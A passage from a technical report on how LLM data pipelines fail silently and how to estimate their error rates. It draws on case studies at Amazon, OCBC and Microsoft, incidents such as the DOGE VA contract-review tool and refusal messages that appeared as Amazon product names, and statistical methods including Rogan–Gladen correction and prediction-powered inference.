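About 4.9% of the texts were therefore bad, not 2.8%, and the reviewers missed about 60% of the bad ones. They missed so many because they accepted nearly all the texts, and 3% of those acceptances were wrong.

The reviewers' error rate of 3.71% is higher than the rejection rate it is supposed to support. Without the separate error rates for acceptances and rejections, it would be consistent with anything from 9,200 to 65,000 bad texts in a million. The number would be lowest if every rejection were a mistake, and highest if every mistake were a wrongly accepted text.

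The corrected figure of 49,000 is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on the 3%. If the team had checked 100 accepted texts and found three mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from 0.6% to 8.5%, or between 6,000 and 83,000 wrongly accepted texts in a million. A larger check would narrow the range, and standard methods can correct an error rate for grader mistakes.

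To save money, Liu and colleagues built an automatic grader that combines fixed rules with an LLM judge. It agreed with the reviewers on 89.57% of texts and cost a two-hundredth as much. But a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them on 97.21%. The grader passed 55% of the texts that reviewers had rejected, and it rejected 8.9% of all texts even though reviewers had accepted them. It may be somewhat more accurate than this, since some of the texts it rejected were probably bad ones that the reviewers had missed.

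An earlier version of the system did much worse, with reviewers rejecting 15% of its texts in a test with 3,000 keywords. For the keyword "Stanley Cup", it wrote about ice hockey, while shoppers were looking for a popular brand of water bottle. An error like this can spoil all 15 texts for a keyword. The team changed the search step to use the products on Amazon's own results page for the keyword, and credits this with most of the improvement. The product information the system retrieved seems to have mattered more here than the choice of model.

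Amazon also ran the adverts in a live experiment, where they got 8% more clicks on mobile and 9% more on desktop than template adverts. This result doesn't depend on a grader, but it doesn't measure accuracy either, because an exaggerated headline might well attract more clicks than an honest one.

### Scanned documents at a bank

The Singapore bank OCBC extracts figures from payslips and company accounts to check its customers' finances. Many of the documents are poor scans in English, Chinese or Indonesian. *Multi-Stage Field Extraction of Financial Documents with OCR and Compact Vision-Language Models* (Jin, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the pipeline. The pipeline straightens and cleans each page image, converts the image to text and searches the text for relevant pages. Only those pages go to a small model that reads both images and text.

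On 92 company reports, this pipeline got 81% of fields right, compared with 9% for a much larger model that received whole documents. In most of its failures, the larger model ran out of memory on long documents and returned nothing. Those errors were easy to detect, but they make the gap weak evidence about which model reads figures better.

*A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version on 120 real customer documents totaling about 3,000 pages, using correct answers supplied by analysts. The pipeline got 96.9% of payslip fields right but only 84.0% of the fields in company accounts, or 87.3% overall. That works out to 97 wrong fields out of 762. Of these, 91 were in the 81 sets of company accounts, an average of more than one wrong field out of seven per set.

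Both papers describe three main kinds of error, without counting how often each occurs.

The first is terminology. Auditors may call the same item "revenue", "income" or "sales", and there are several kinds of profit. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the model returned "other profit" as net profit and a drawdown of borrowings as a dividend. OCBC's prompt for dividends lists five things the model must not extract, including dividends declared but not yet paid.

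Scanning errors are the second kind. A stamp or a faint scan can hide the keyword that the search step needs, so the right page never reaches the model. When Han and colleagues switched to a different program for converting images to text but kept the same model, accuracy fell from 87% to 75%.

The third kind involves currency units. Indonesian accounts may state amounts in thousands of rupiah ("ribuan rupiah") or millions of rupiah ("juta rupiah"). A model that misses the label makes the same silent error as the pipeline that stored 4,812 without "in thousands".

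Regulators require OCBC staff to review every extracted field before anyone makes a decision based on it. The 87% figure is for the output before this review. The number of errors that remain afterwards is unknown, but the advert reviewers' record suggests it may not be close to zero.

### Bank transactions of small businesses

Lenders classify a company's bank transactions to see how much it spends on things such as rent, tax and loan repayments. The descriptions are short and cryptic, such as "PAYROLL 0456 BULKPAY". In *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation*, Aluffi, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with FinBERT, a much smaller language model trained on financial text. GPT-4o, given detailed guidelines but no examples, classified 60.4% of transactions correctly. FinBERT classified 73.4% correctly after the team trained it on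 made-up transactions modelled on real ones and adjusted its output to match the actual frequency of each category.

Many errors come from missing context. For example, an electrical engineering firm pays many contractors whose names sound like energy suppliers, so a model that isn't told what the firm does may label these payments as utility bills.

The 13-point gap is mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current model given some examples from the same firm might do much better. The team also ran GPT-4o only once, and FinBERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.1 points across five test splits.

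FinBERT's confidence scores were more useful than its overall accuracy suggests. When it gave its answer a probability above 80%, it was right about 90% of the time, so the lender could send the transactions with lower probabilities to a person. The published tests cover only a few manufacturers, but the lender already uses the system for more than 50 firms in 15 sectors.

### Throughput and failed calls at Microsoft

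Microsoft's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* describes a pipeline that labels Bing Chat conversations by topic, user expertise and user satisfaction. The pipeline handles hundreds of millions of conversations a week, so its main constraint is how much text the models accept per minute.

Microsoft's limit was 80,000 tokens a minute for GPT-4 and 2 million for GPT-4o mini. If each conversation took 1,000 tokens, one GPT-4o mini connection could label about 20 million conversations a week, so labeling 200 million in a week would take ten connections. This is why the pipeline spreads its calls over several connections.

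When a call fails or takes too long, the program retries it, waiting longer after each failure. It also tracks the failure rate and response time, and sends fewer calls at once when either gets worse. It saves results at intervals so that a network fault doesn't wipe out a whole job.

Microsoft gives no failure rate, but a hypothetical example shows why the cause of failures matters. If 2% of calls fail at random and the program tries each call up to three times, only 1,600 of 200 million conversations would end up without a label. But if 0.5% of conversations are so long that they time out on every attempt, a million would have no label, and any statistic about how people use the chatbot would underrepresent long conversations.

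The pipeline also repairs answers that don't match the list of permitted labels. Changing "created" to "create" is harmless, but the pipeline also relabels invalid classifications, which is riskier because it can hide errors that would otherwise be obvious.

Microsoft also tried putting ten conversations in each prompt. When it reran the same prompt, 15% to 20% of the topic labels changed on average. Microsoft gives no comparable figure for one conversation per prompt, so it's unclear how much of the change came from grouping. As a remedy, it suggests asking a model to find the wrong labels and then reclassifying those conversations. That would help only if the model can recognise the errors, which models often failed to do in the experiments on silent tool errors.

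### Limits of self-reported results

Company reports cover inputs that researchers would be unlikely to invent, such as a stamp over a key word or a water bottle with a name like a hockey trophy's. This makes them a good guide to the kinds of error a company should test for, but the error rates they give are harder to rely on.

Companies choose what to publish, and a pipeline that never worked well enough to launch is unlikely to become a paper. eisenhauerio's *Catalog AI*, a course notebook based on a Harvard Business Review article, describes Amazon's early attempts to rewrite titles and descriptions with language models. Most of the early outputs were unreliable, and only a small fraction improved sales. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, but it suggests that the published accuracy rates come from later, better versions, so an ordinary company's first pipeline may do worse.

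Choosing the best of several set-ups can also inflate a result slightly. Han and colleagues tested five combinations of model and text-recognition program, which scored between 65% and 87%. The best combination got only 15 more of the 762 fields right than the second best, so its lead could easily be luck. The team had also written its prompts mainly for the combination that scored best.

The data are private, usually for good reasons (a bank can't publish its customers' payslips), so outsiders can check little more than the arithmetic. For example, the OCBC paper reports 89 company accounts and 31 payslips in one place, but 81 and 39 in another. Only the second pair fits the published accuracy figures. The mistake is probably harmless, but outsiders can't check the documents for more serious ones.

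In the attribute study, Claude models chose most of the attributes, wrote the training answers and graded the results. If they all make the same mistake, such as treating every cup as 8 ounces, the small model will learn it and the judge will mark it correct. The only protection against this is the 500 products that people graded, less than 0.002% of the catalogue. That sample is large enough to estimate the average error rate, but it could easily miss a mistake confined to one of several thousand categories.

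## Incident reports and surveys

Most of what outsiders know about failed pipelines comes from journalists who obtained the code or operators who wrote up what went wrong.

### A tool for cancelling contracts

In February 2025, President Trump ordered US government agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans and pays them benefits, had about 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, enlisted Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. Lavingia started on March 17 and finished the first version of an AI review tool on his second day.

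The tool flagged over 2,000 contracts as "munchable", Lavingia's word for contracts that the VA could cancel. The newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source, and Lavingia also put the code online. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the prompts, so outsiders can trace many of the errors to particular instructions.

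The tool made two passes over each contract, using older OpenAI models. In the first, the model extracted ten details, such as the vendor and the total value, and wrote "Not found" for anything missing. In the second, it classified the contract as munchable or not. Both prompts included only the contract's first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said the VA had a contract only for an older model, while experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take inputs more than 50 times as long. None of the ten extracted fields recorded whether the program had cut the text, so readers of the output couldn't tell whether a decision was based on the first few pages or the whole contract.

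The first pass recorded about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, or $37 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so the recorded value was almost 1,000 times too high. ProPublica calls these values hallucinated, but it also found that the model sometimes read an outdated version of a contract or picked an irrelevant number from the page. The repeated figure suggests that many of the documents shared a passage containing it, though ProPublica does not say where it came from. The tool didn't need a model for this step, because USASpending, a public database of federal spending, already had the correct values.

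The second pass used vague criteria. The prompt told the model to spare "direct patient care" and consultants whose work VA staff couldn't do, and to mark as "munchable" anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" or easy for in-house staff to take over. But it gave no information about what staff the VA had. The model flagged over 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could easily do the work, and also flagged several contracts for office internet connections.

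Some instructions also conflicted. The prompt exempted the maintenance of critical medical equipment but listed "healthcare technology management", the hospital term for managing and maintaining medical equipment, as munchable.

One contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The first pass returned "Not found" for every field, and the second pass still labelled the contract munchable. The stated reason was that there was no evidence of direct clinical support.

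A later part of the prompt listed clarifications "based on past analysis errors", all of which were instructions to flag more contracts. Lavingia guessed that somebody at DOGE had complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. Changes like these can reduce the number of contracts missed, but not the number flagged by mistake.

Simple checks would have exposed each of these faults:

| Fault | Check |
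|---|---|
| The model read only the first 10,000 characters | Count the contracts longer than that |
| About 1,100 contracts had the same value | List the most common values and how often each occurs |
| Other values were wrong | Compare a few dozen with USASpending |
| The model judged a contract it knew nothing about | Count the flagged contracts with "Not found" in key fields |
| The criteria were vague | Have two contract specialists apply them to the same 50 contracts and compare the answers |
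| The model flagged audits that the prompt told it to spare | Search the flagged contracts for "audit" and "accreditation" |
| The corrections all went in one direction | Read random samples of both flagged and spared contracts |

Most of these checks take a few lines of code or an afternoon of reading. Contract values vary so much that a figure repeated 1,100 times would appear at the top of a frequency list. Only the checks on the criteria and the random samples need people who know how the VA works, and those checks are also the most likely to identify contracts that are necessary, such as one for an office's internet connection.

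### The replies, and what happened to the contracts

Lavingia acknowledged that the tool made mistakes, which he blamed partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said VA staff later corrected the wrong values and nobody terminated a contract without human review.

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". In a later statement to ProPublica, he said that subject-matter experts, senior leaders and contracting officials had taken part in the decisions, and that the cancellations would not harm veterans' care.

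VA staff did not always have much time for such reviews. The department's inspector general examined the cancellations and reported in September 2026. According to *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about the report, officials received 1,049 contract actions on February 21, 2025, and had less than 11 hours to review them. That would be 38 seconds each for one person working alone. Several offices shared the work, but some didn't finish, and the terminations went ahead anyway. The inspector general also found that staff generally followed the rules for terminating contracts (Heckman, 2026, *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). This rush was almost a month before the tool existed, so it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the tool's list.

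ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. The published numbers don't establish that the tool influenced these cancellations. The VA had announced 585 cancellations on March 3, two weeks before Lavingia started, according to a letter from two members of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025). Their staff counted more than 650 terminations between January 20 and May 30, or about 0.9% of the VA's contracts. Two dozen of the 2,000 flagged contracts is 1.2%, which is hardly higher. However, ProPublica's count is a minimum, so the actual rate and the tool's influence may be much greater.

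The VA also made huge errors that nobody has traced to the tool. *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) reports that a list of cancelled contracts valued one at $44.8 billion, when the federal database showed about $85 million. That entry made up 37% of the list's total. In another case, a faulty dashboard inflated a $74 million contract to $21 billion. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the VA first put its terminated contracts at $120.9 billion, but the inspector general found only $1.1 billion. Comparing the largest values with the database would have caught both inflated contract values.

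### Refusals sold as furniture

In January 2024, a dresser was on sale on Amazon under a name that began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request it goes against OpenAI use policy". Tangermann found similar names on other products, including a recliner and a bamboo lounger (*Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*). A listing for a hose also included the reason for the refusal, which was that the request involved trademarked brand names.

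This is an example of "refusal stored as data" in the table of failure types. We don't know how the sellers made their listings, and some may have pasted the text in by hand. However, the dresser's name ended in "users-Brown", which suggests that a program added the colour to whatever text the model returned.

Other listings contained unfilled placeholders, such as "[task 1], [task 2], and [task 3]" where the uses of a set of outdoor chairs should have been. A search for square brackets and phrases such as "I cannot fulfill" would have caught both kinds of error before publication. Tangermann found more examples by searching Amazon. A phrase search misses refusals worded in unexpected ways, so a program should also check the provider's refusal marker where there is one.

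Amazon removed the listings and said it was improving its systems. But the dresser's listing also gave the number of drawers as two, while the photo showed three. No phrase search would find that error, and a journalist would probably never have looked at the listing if the product's name hadn't been strange.

### Twenty-two silent incidents in one system

An operator who investigates every failure can record some of the less obvious ones. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026. It collects notes, writes digests and sends them to its owner through messaging apps. Nine of its roughly 40 scheduled jobs call a language model.

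Wu analysed 22 incidents from April 9 to June 2, 2026. Each had a period in which something was failing but every automatic indicator looked normal.

| Type of incident | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating system | 1 | A safety command existed on the development machine but not on the Mac that ran the assistant |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A program identified fields by line number, and when the model left out a line, every later field shifted |
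| Error hidden or stripped of its cause | 5 | An alert said only "Bad Gateway", when the real cause was a used-up quota |
| Error turned into plausible text | 4 | A digest reported a crisis that never happened |
| Missed step or blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | Nobody added a finished job to the schedule, so it never ran |

The false digest began with one malformed character in a web page. The character cut off a request to the model, and the server replied with an error page. The program should have logged the error message, but it wrote it to the same channel as its results, so the next step stored it as data. A second model call searched the stored notes for patterns, found error messages, and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face hosts AI models.) The assistant then sent this analysis to its owner as a routine news digest.

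Wu added several safeguards, but the most important was a one-line change that sent error messages to the right place. A product pipeline could fail in the same way if a supplier's website returned an error page and the program passed it to the model as a listing. Checking the status code and searching the inputs for error messages would catch this.

According to Wu, the silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, but both figures are doubtful. The paper also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed, which would put the minimum below 13 hours. The 60-day case was a failing backup, and Wu elsewhere calls it a "60-day investigation", so the operator must have known about the problem for much of that time. The investigation took so long partly because the operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the program recorded this as normal.

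A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures. The system's 4,286 automated tests found almost none, largely because an error that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. Of 827 automatic checks, 67 ran no code and reported success for months. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking something and noticing that the new check for it did not fail. A company can test its own checks the same way, by planting a few wrong values and counting how many the checks catch.

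Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the existing checks could have caught them. The checks could not have fully caught any of the incidents, and would have given partial early warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. Twelve of the incidents involved something that no check had been designed to cover. The right check is much easier to name once the error is known, which is a good reason for caution about the list of checks for the VA tool.

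The study has serious limits. It covers eight weeks of one system, which Wu, an independent researcher, built and operates. Wu and the AI model Claude classified the incidents together, with no independent coders, and Claude also drafted the paper. Most of the incidents were ordinary software faults. Even one of the four cases of plausible false text came from a simple fallback program that ran after the model call had failed.

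The 70% figure in particular is unlikely to carry over to large pipelines. Wu's assistant sends a few messages a day to an owner who reads them closely and sets aside half an hour a week to look for problems. Many of the same failures would probably last longer in a pipeline with a million outputs, because it has no such reader.

### A survey of finance professionals

Surveys can reach people who would never file an incident report. In September 2026, the software company Macabacus announced a survey result under the headline *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026). *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an error had reached "a client or internal decision-maker" in the past year, and 38% were confident that none had. An error that only a manager saw would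 therefore count towards the 62%, although the Macabacus headline mentions only clients. Randall's headline goes further by presenting the beliefs of individuals as a fact about firms.

Many of the 62% chose "probably, but no one noticed". Randall gives their share as 46% but leaves it unclear whether this means 46% of all respondents or of the 62%. If the rest of the 62% gave a firmer yes, they made up either 16% or about 33% of all respondents.

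Macabacus sells tools for checking financial documents, so it benefits from a high number. It surveyed its own 75,000 users, but neither the press release nor Randall's article gives the number who replied or the full wording of the question. People who had seen an error may have been more likely to answer.

It would be hard to infer error rates even from a perfect survey of this kind. If someone sends 100 documents a year and each has a 1% chance of containing an unnoticed AI error, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The chance is also 63% with 1,000 documents and a 0.1% chance each, so the survey result fits either rate. The result also comes from presentations and financial models that people produce with AI and usually check, rather than from pipelines that store answers unread.

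### Why incident records can't give error rates

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure is possible and how it can happen. The VA code shows how a program can turn missing information into a recommendation, and Wu's false digest shows how an error message can lead to false news. Other companies can test for these mechanisms even if they don't know how common they are.

Estimating an error rate from incident records requires knowing how many outputs there were and what share of the errors people noticed and reported. Suppose a catalogue contains 100 titles that are refusal messages and 10,000 wrong tank capacities, and people report half of the refusals but only one in 1,000 of the wrong capacities. The record would contain 50 refusals and 10 wrong capacities, so refusals would look five times as common as wrong capacities, when wrong capacities are actually 100 times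 as common as refusals.

Wu's study has the same bias, as Wu acknowledges, because it includes only failures that somebody eventually found. Any still undetected in June 2026 are missing, and they may include the longest-lasting ones. Faults at a model provider are also easy to miss because the pipeline's owner sees at most that some answers have changed.

Whether a case becomes public can depend on luck. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* says that a source approached one of the reporters with internal documents, and the team later received the code on a memory card. A private company's faulty pipeline might never become public, because nobody leaks information about it or no reporter is willing to spend weeks on it.

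Public incident databases mostly repeat such press reports, so they add little independent evidence. The AI Incident Database's entry *Custom LLM-based contract classifier ("Munchable" tool)* is based on two reports and qualifies its claims with "purported" and "allegedly". In the OECD's entry *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings*, both the summary and the explanation of why the case counts as an incident are AI-generated.

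Internal records may be no better. FedAgent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* reports that the VA's health service had no formal way to identify or track risks from generative AI. The review covered AI use in clinical settings rather than data pipelines, but an organisation without such a system could report no failures even if it had many.

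## Estimating the error rate of a run

A company can estimate the error rate of its own pipeline by having people check an audit sample, which is a random sample of the outputs. Incident records can't give this rate. Checking the sample mainly takes human time, so many teams also use an LLM judge. With a judge, the same number of human labels can give a more precise estimate, but only if the team uses the right statistics.

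### A random sample

Every output in the run needs a known chance of being selected for checking. Checking only the first 500 listings, or the ones customers complained about, would give the error rate for those listings rather than for the whole run. The people who check the outputs also need to see the inputs, but shouldn't see the judge's verdict, which might sway them.

Suppose people check 1,000 random listings from a run of one million and find 40 wrong. The estimated error rate *p* is 4%. Its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the sample size, or 0.62 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 2.8% to 5.2%, or 28,000 to 52,000 wrong listings. The size of the run hardly affects the precision, so a sample of 1,000 would be about as precise for a run of 100,000.

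If the sample contains no errors, this formula gives a standard error of zero, the same flaw that SUPG has in small samples. With a true error rate of *p*, the chance that all *n* items are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if people find no errors in *n* items, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0 to about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Even if they find no errors in 300 items, the error rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 wrong listings in a million. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would have to check 3,000 items and find no errors.

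Random sampling works poorly for very rare failures. If one output in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 labeled outputs has a 99% chance of containing no dangerous ones. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured failure rates as low as a few in 100,000 with a method that samples failures more often than random sampling does. With the same number of labels, random sampling found no failures for most of the paper's targets.

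The team should also fix the sample size in advance, rather than check items in small lots and stop when the interval looks good, because ordinary confidence intervals are valid for only one look at the data. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 audits that recalculated the interval after every item, up to 3,000 items. The 95% interval contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A betting method similar to BARGAIN's achieved 99.5%, but with wider intervals.

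An LLM judge can reduce the number of human labels these methods need. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used three cheap judges, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, to estimate what share of news headlines were misinformation. Its method needed 616 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the next best method needed 742. By the usual formula, a simple random sample of fixed size, analyzed once, would need only about 380, so a team that doesn't need to stop early is better off using one.

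### Rare categories and expensive errors

If one listing in 200 is a child car seat, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about five of them, which is too few to say anything about car seats. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the run into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. If stratum *j* makes up a share *wⱼ* of the run and people find an error rate of *pⱼ* in *nⱼ* labels, then:

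estimate = Σ *wⱼpⱼ*

variance = Σ *wⱼ*² *pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*)/*nⱼ*

The weights are essential. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) estimated the share of major errors in 46,479 machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Its sample of 3,000 deliberately included the 500 riskiest translations, 28.0% of which had major errors. In the whole sample, the rate was 6.9%. After weighting each stratum by its true size, the estimate was only 2.9%. (The labels came from a panel of language models, so even this figure is not a human error rate.)

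Stratifying by the model's own confidence can help even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the scores are only used to sort items into groups. How the labels are divided among the strata matters more. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, with 200 labels per audit. The typical error of the estimate was 4.6 points when every stratum got the same number of labels, and 2.5 points when larger strata got more. A plain random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than not stratifying.

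Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of labels by assigning them to each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. The same rule applies when estimating the cost of errors instead of their number. Suppose a run has 20,000 best sellers, where 3% of listings are wrong and each error costs $20, and 980,000 other listings, where 4% are wrong and each error costs $0.20. The best sellers have 1.5% of the errors but 60% of the cost.

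Neyman allocation would give the best sellers 2% of the labels for estimating the error rate and 64% for estimating the cost. A team therefore has to decide which estimate it needs before it draws the sample. If it wants both, it can choose an allocation between the two, as long as it applies the weights afterwards.

### Why a judge's raw rate is biased

An LLM judge can grade every listing in the run, which removes nearly all sampling error. But as with the banned products, the share of listings it flags usually differs from the true error rate, because its false flags and missed errors rarely cancel out.

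Suppose 39,000 of a million listings are wrong. The judge has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 31,200 of them. Its specificity is 97%, so it also flags 3% of the 961,000 correct listings, or 28,830. In total it flags about 60,000, so using its flag rate as the error rate would give 6% instead of 3.9%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true error rate. For this judge, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 13%, because false flags outnumber missed errors, and too low when the true rate is above 13%. Most pipelines worth running are well below 13%, so a judge like this will usually overstate their error rates.

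*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) provides a real example at a low error rate. In a pilot with 100 items, a pair of judges caught every severe error that a human expert found and had a specificity of 91%. But only two of their 11 flags were right, so they reported about five times as many severe errors as the expert.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. They write it for accuracy, but it works the same way for error rates. Let *θ* be the true error rate, *q* the share of items the judge flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The flags come from wrong items and right items:

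*q* = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives:

*θ* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

If the judge flags 6% of items, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the estimate is 0.03/0.77, or 3.9%. But the answer depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated error rate | Wrong listings in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3.9% | 39,000 |
| 0.96 | 2.6% | 26,000 |
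| 0.95 | 1.3% | 13,000 |
| 0.94 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.93 | −1.4% | Impossible |

Sensitivity matters much less. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the first estimate only from 3.9% to 3.4%. The correction is fragile at low error rates because almost all items are correct, so a small change in how often the judge flags correct items can account for all of its flags.

The team has to estimate both rates from items that people have labelled. With 1,000 random labels, about 961 items would be right, and the 95% interval for the specificity would run from 95.9% to 98.1%. Lee and colleagues give a formula that carries this uncertainty into the final interval. If *m*₁ of the labelled items are wrong, *m*₀ are right, and the judge has graded *n* others, then:

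variance = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *θ*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀]/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

They also add a couple of imaginary observations to each count so that the interval stays reliable in small samples. In their simulations with 200 human labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw judge rate almost never contained it, except where the judge's false positives and false negatives happened to cancel out.

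In the example, with a million judge verdicts, the formula gives a standard error of 0.76 points. The same 1,000 human labels without any judge would give 0.61 points, so the team would have paid for a million judge calls and got a less precise estimate.

Choosing which items to label can help a little. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten right and ten wrong items first, then dividing the remaining labels according to how often the judge errs on each kind. Choi and colleagues' version of this rule would make about 9% of the labelled items in the example wrong ones, compared with 4% in a random sample. Labelling equal numbers of right and wrong items would raise the standard error to 0.96 points. These rules are hard to apply in practice because nobody knows which items are wrong until people have checked them.

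### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the judge's rate over all items and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on a random sample:

estimate = (judge's mean over all items) + (mean of human label − judge label in the sample)

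Here a label is 1 for a wrong item and 0 for a right one. The judge's mean has an expected value of *q*, and the average difference has an expected value of *θ* − *q*. These add up to *θ*, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes it less precise.

Suppose the judge flags 6.0% of the million listings, and people then label 1,000 random ones:

| | Judge flagged | Judge passed | Total |
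|---|---|---|---|
| People found it wrong | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| People found it right | 29 | 926 | 955 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The human labels alone give an estimate of 4.5%. But the judge flagged 6.5% of the sample and only 6.0% of the run, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of errors than the run. PPI adjusts for this by adding the average difference between the human labels and the judge's labels to the judge's rate for the run. The average difference is (45 − 65)/1,000, or −2.0 points, so the estimate is 6.0% − 2.0% = 4.0%.

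Plain PPI trusts the judge's rate fully, even if half of its flags are false. A refined version called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a factor *λ*:

estimate = human mean in the sample + *λ* × (judge's mean over all items − judge's mean in the sample)

With *λ* = 0 this is the human estimate, and with *λ* = 1 it is plain PPI. The best *λ* depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. For yes-or-no labels and a very large run, using the best *λ* is equivalent to weighting the error rates among flagged and passed items by each group's share of the run. Among the items people checked, 36 of the 65 the judge had flagged were wrong (55%), as were 9 of the 935 it had passed (1.0%). The judge flagged 6% of the run and passed 94%, so the estimate is 0.06 × 55% + 0.94 × 1.0%, or 4.2%.

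When the judge has graded the whole run, plain PPI is more precise than human labels alone if *d* − *b*² is less than *θ*(1 − *θ*), where *d* is the share of items on which the judge and people disagree and *b* is the judge's bias. At low error rates, this roughly means that disagreements must be rarer than errors. The table has 38 disagreements and 45 errors, so plain PPI barely helps. It would help more with the judge in Amazon's attribute study, which disagreed with people on 9% of values when about 15% were wrong. With enough labels, PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone, however often the judge and people disagree.

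### How much a judge is worth

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the precision of each method. It proves that PPI++ is more precise than plain PPI, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen, whenever the judge is imperfect and the labels are a random sample of the same items. The table applies the paper's formulas to a run with an error rate of 3.9%, a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and 1,000 random human labels. It shows how many human labels would be needed to get the same precision without a judge.

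| Method | Specificity 95% | Specificity 97% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 410 | 650 | 1,480 |
| Plain PPI | 690 | 1,030 | 2,150 |
| PPI++ | 1,410 | 1,650 | 2,480 |

A judge needs a specificity of about 98% to be of any use here with Rogan–Gladen, but with PPI++ even the worst of these judges improves the estimate as much as 400 extra labels would.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports earlier research showing that such methods can at most halve the number of human labels needed when the judge is only as accurate as the model it grades. In this example, the judge with 97% specificity and the pipeline are both right on about 96% of items, so the limit applies, and 1,650 is indeed less than twice 1,000.

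Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer. With about 45 human labels and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. A 96-point interval is useless because it covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. These judges were not much better than chance, though, which widens the Rogan–Gladen intervals most because that method divides by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is zero for a judge at chance.

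Other studies found less benefit from using judges. Choi and colleagues had eight models check each other's answers and found that a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Even though Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, an audit that used it would have needed four times as many human labels as one without a judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on chatbot comparisons, and none of them beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

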